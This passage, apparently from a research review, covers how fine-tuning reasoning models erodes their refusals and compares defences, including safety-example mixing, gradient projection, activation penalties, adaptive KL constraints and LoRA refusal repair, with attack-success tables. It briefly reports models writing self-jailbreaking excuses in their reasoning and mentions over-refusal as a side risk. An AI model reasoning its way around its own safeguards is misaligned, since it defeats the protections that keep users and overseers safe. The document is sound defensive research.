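A lower learning rate for more steps is the simplest alternative, because it aims to reach full accuracy with less damage along the way. A calculation for plain gradient descent indicates how much it could help. Let g be the gradient of the task loss and s the gradient of the loss on examples of refusal. One step at learning rate η lowers the task loss by about η‖g‖² and raises the refusal-example loss by at most

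−η (s · g) + ½ K η² ‖g‖²

where K limits how quickly s can change as the weights move. Dividing by the progress on the task gives a limit on the damage per unit of learning:

−(s · g) / ‖g‖² + ½ K η

The first term is positive when the two gradients conflict. It doesn't depend on the learning rate, while the second term shrinks as the rate falls. A lower rate can therefore prevent the extra damage from large steps, but not the damage from a direct conflict between the task and refusal. Large steps did disproportionate harm in the learning-rate sweeps, which suggests that the second term can matter a great deal. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* reports conflicting gradients, which suggests that the first term isn't zero either.

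None of the studies described here compared a short run at a high learning rate with a long run at a low learning rate that reached the same accuracy, so it is unclear which preserves more refusals.

### Adding safety examples

Yong and Bach added safety examples to s1.1's training data and retrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture with the original s1.1 settings. They drew the safety examples at random from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples in which written reasoning applies a safety policy to a request. With only 50 safety examples, the model refused more than 95% of the harmful requests, and its scores on GPQA and MATH500 did not get worse.

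Without safety examples, the reasoning models had ASRs of at least 60%, so adding the 50 examples avoided more than 90% of the refusal loss. It also kept the reasoning gain and required about 5% more training. No early-stopping result described here comes close to that. However, the model still invented excuses in its reasoning. About 37% of its safe responses contained a self-jailbreaking passage before the refusal.

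Safety examples were less effective in the 20-epoch runs on mathematics and code. The table directly compares the ASR under early stopping with the ASR under DeepAlign, the strongest of the four defences in those runs.

| Model and data | Plain, 5 epochs | DeepAlign, 20 epochs | DeepAlign, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 7.6% | 7.3% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 29.4% | 28.3% | 17.0% |
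| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 14.5% | 18.9% | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 28.5% | 25.0% | 10.8% |
| Mistral-7B, code | 34.5% | 38.3% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 27.0% | 32.0% | 13.9% |

Plain training for 5 epochs was about as safe as training with DeepAlign for 20. Combining DeepAlign with the 5-epoch limit was much safer than either alone, so developers who add safety examples still have reason to avoid training too long. The result for s1.1 may differ because its training was shorter, or because its safety examples matched the reasoning format of the other data.

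### Constraining the updates

Other methods keep the length of training the same but restrict how training changes the model. At each step, *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* computes a safety gradient from a single harmful request paired with a refusal. If the task gradient points against the safety gradient, the method removes the part of the task gradient that lies along the safety gradient's roughly ten main directions.

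Zhu and colleagues instead add a penalty to the training loss:

loss = task loss + 0.5 × average of d²

Here d is how far the model's internal state in a layer has moved along a "safety direction", computed by comparing refusals with compliant answers to 520 harmful requests. It is averaged over a chosen set of layers. For the 3B model, a penalty on seven layers failed because the movement persisted in later layers, so the penalty was extended to 14 layers.

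The table compares both methods with plain fine-tuning. Each cell gives the result before fine-tuning, after plain fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with the method. Accuracy is measured on GSM8K for gradient projection and on GPQA for the penalty.

| Method and model | Unsafe answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Projection, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5%, 7.6%, 0.0% | 76.7%, 84.9%, 84.7% |
| Projection, Mistral-7B | 23.6%, 29.4%, 1.8% | 28.5%, 51.5%, 51.5% |
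| Projection, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1%, 14.5%, 0.3% | 70.6%, 80.9%, 80.9% |
| Penalty, Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0%, 20.3%, 10.0% | 29.7%, 28.6%, 25.9% |
| Penalty, Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3%, 25.3%, 11.3% | 33.3%, 35.7%, 31.3% |

In these results, gradient projection kept at least 98% of the accuracy gain and left every model safer than before training. This is surprising because the method never trains on refusals and only removes parts of the task updates. The paper attributes the improvement to some task updates that happen to strengthen safety. However, a model that had become too cautious would also have a low attack success rate (ASR), and the paper reports no test on harmless prompts that look suspicious.

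The penalty brought harmfulness back to its original level or below, but GPQA accuracy ended lower than in both the original and the plainly trained models. These differences are at the edge of sampling error. On the 2024 AIME, the 7B model scored 15.0% with the penalty, up from 10.8% with plain training, while the 3B model scored 3.8%, down from 5.8%. In the 7B model, the penalty worked by making long thinking less common, so it may have protected refusals partly by stopping the model from learning what the data taught. Zhu and colleagues also chose the layers using the requests from their safety test, so the results may look better than they would on new requests.

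*Learning to Stay Safe* adjusts the strength of the constraint during training. Its loss is

(1 − β) × task loss + β × KL divergence from the original model

β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) × s

where s is a risk score between 0 and 1. The score comes either from a small classifier that reads the model's internal state before it answers or from a judge model that grades its answers. When s is high, the original model's behaviour counts for more and the training data for less.

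On harmless data, most examples should have a low risk score, so β should stay near its minimum and act as a weak, nearly constant pull towards the original model. This may explain why the method improved both accuracy and safety in the 20-epoch GSM8K runs. It could have helped partly by limiting an overlong run, as an earlier checkpoint might have done. Even on purely harmful data, where plain training gave ASRs of about 97%, a fixed constraint lowered them to between 4% and 14%. Adapting the constraint to risk lowered them further for four of the five models, to between 2% and 9%.

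### Repairing refusals afterwards

A developer can also complete the reasoning training and then restore refusals in a second stage. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained three DeepSeek reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion weights on harmful requests paired with refusals, and measured safety and reasoning accuracy after every epoch. When they updated all the weights, the models became safer but reasoned less well. With LoRA, the models became about as safe and stayed close to their original reasoning accuracy, apart from slight drops such as the 14B model's on coding. A LoRA rank of 1, the smallest possible, was enough to get this result.

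Choosing a checkpoint is easier in this second stage because the model can already reason, and the developer only has to stop once it refuses reliably. The training data contain only refusals, so the main risk of training too long is that the model will also refuse harmless requests.
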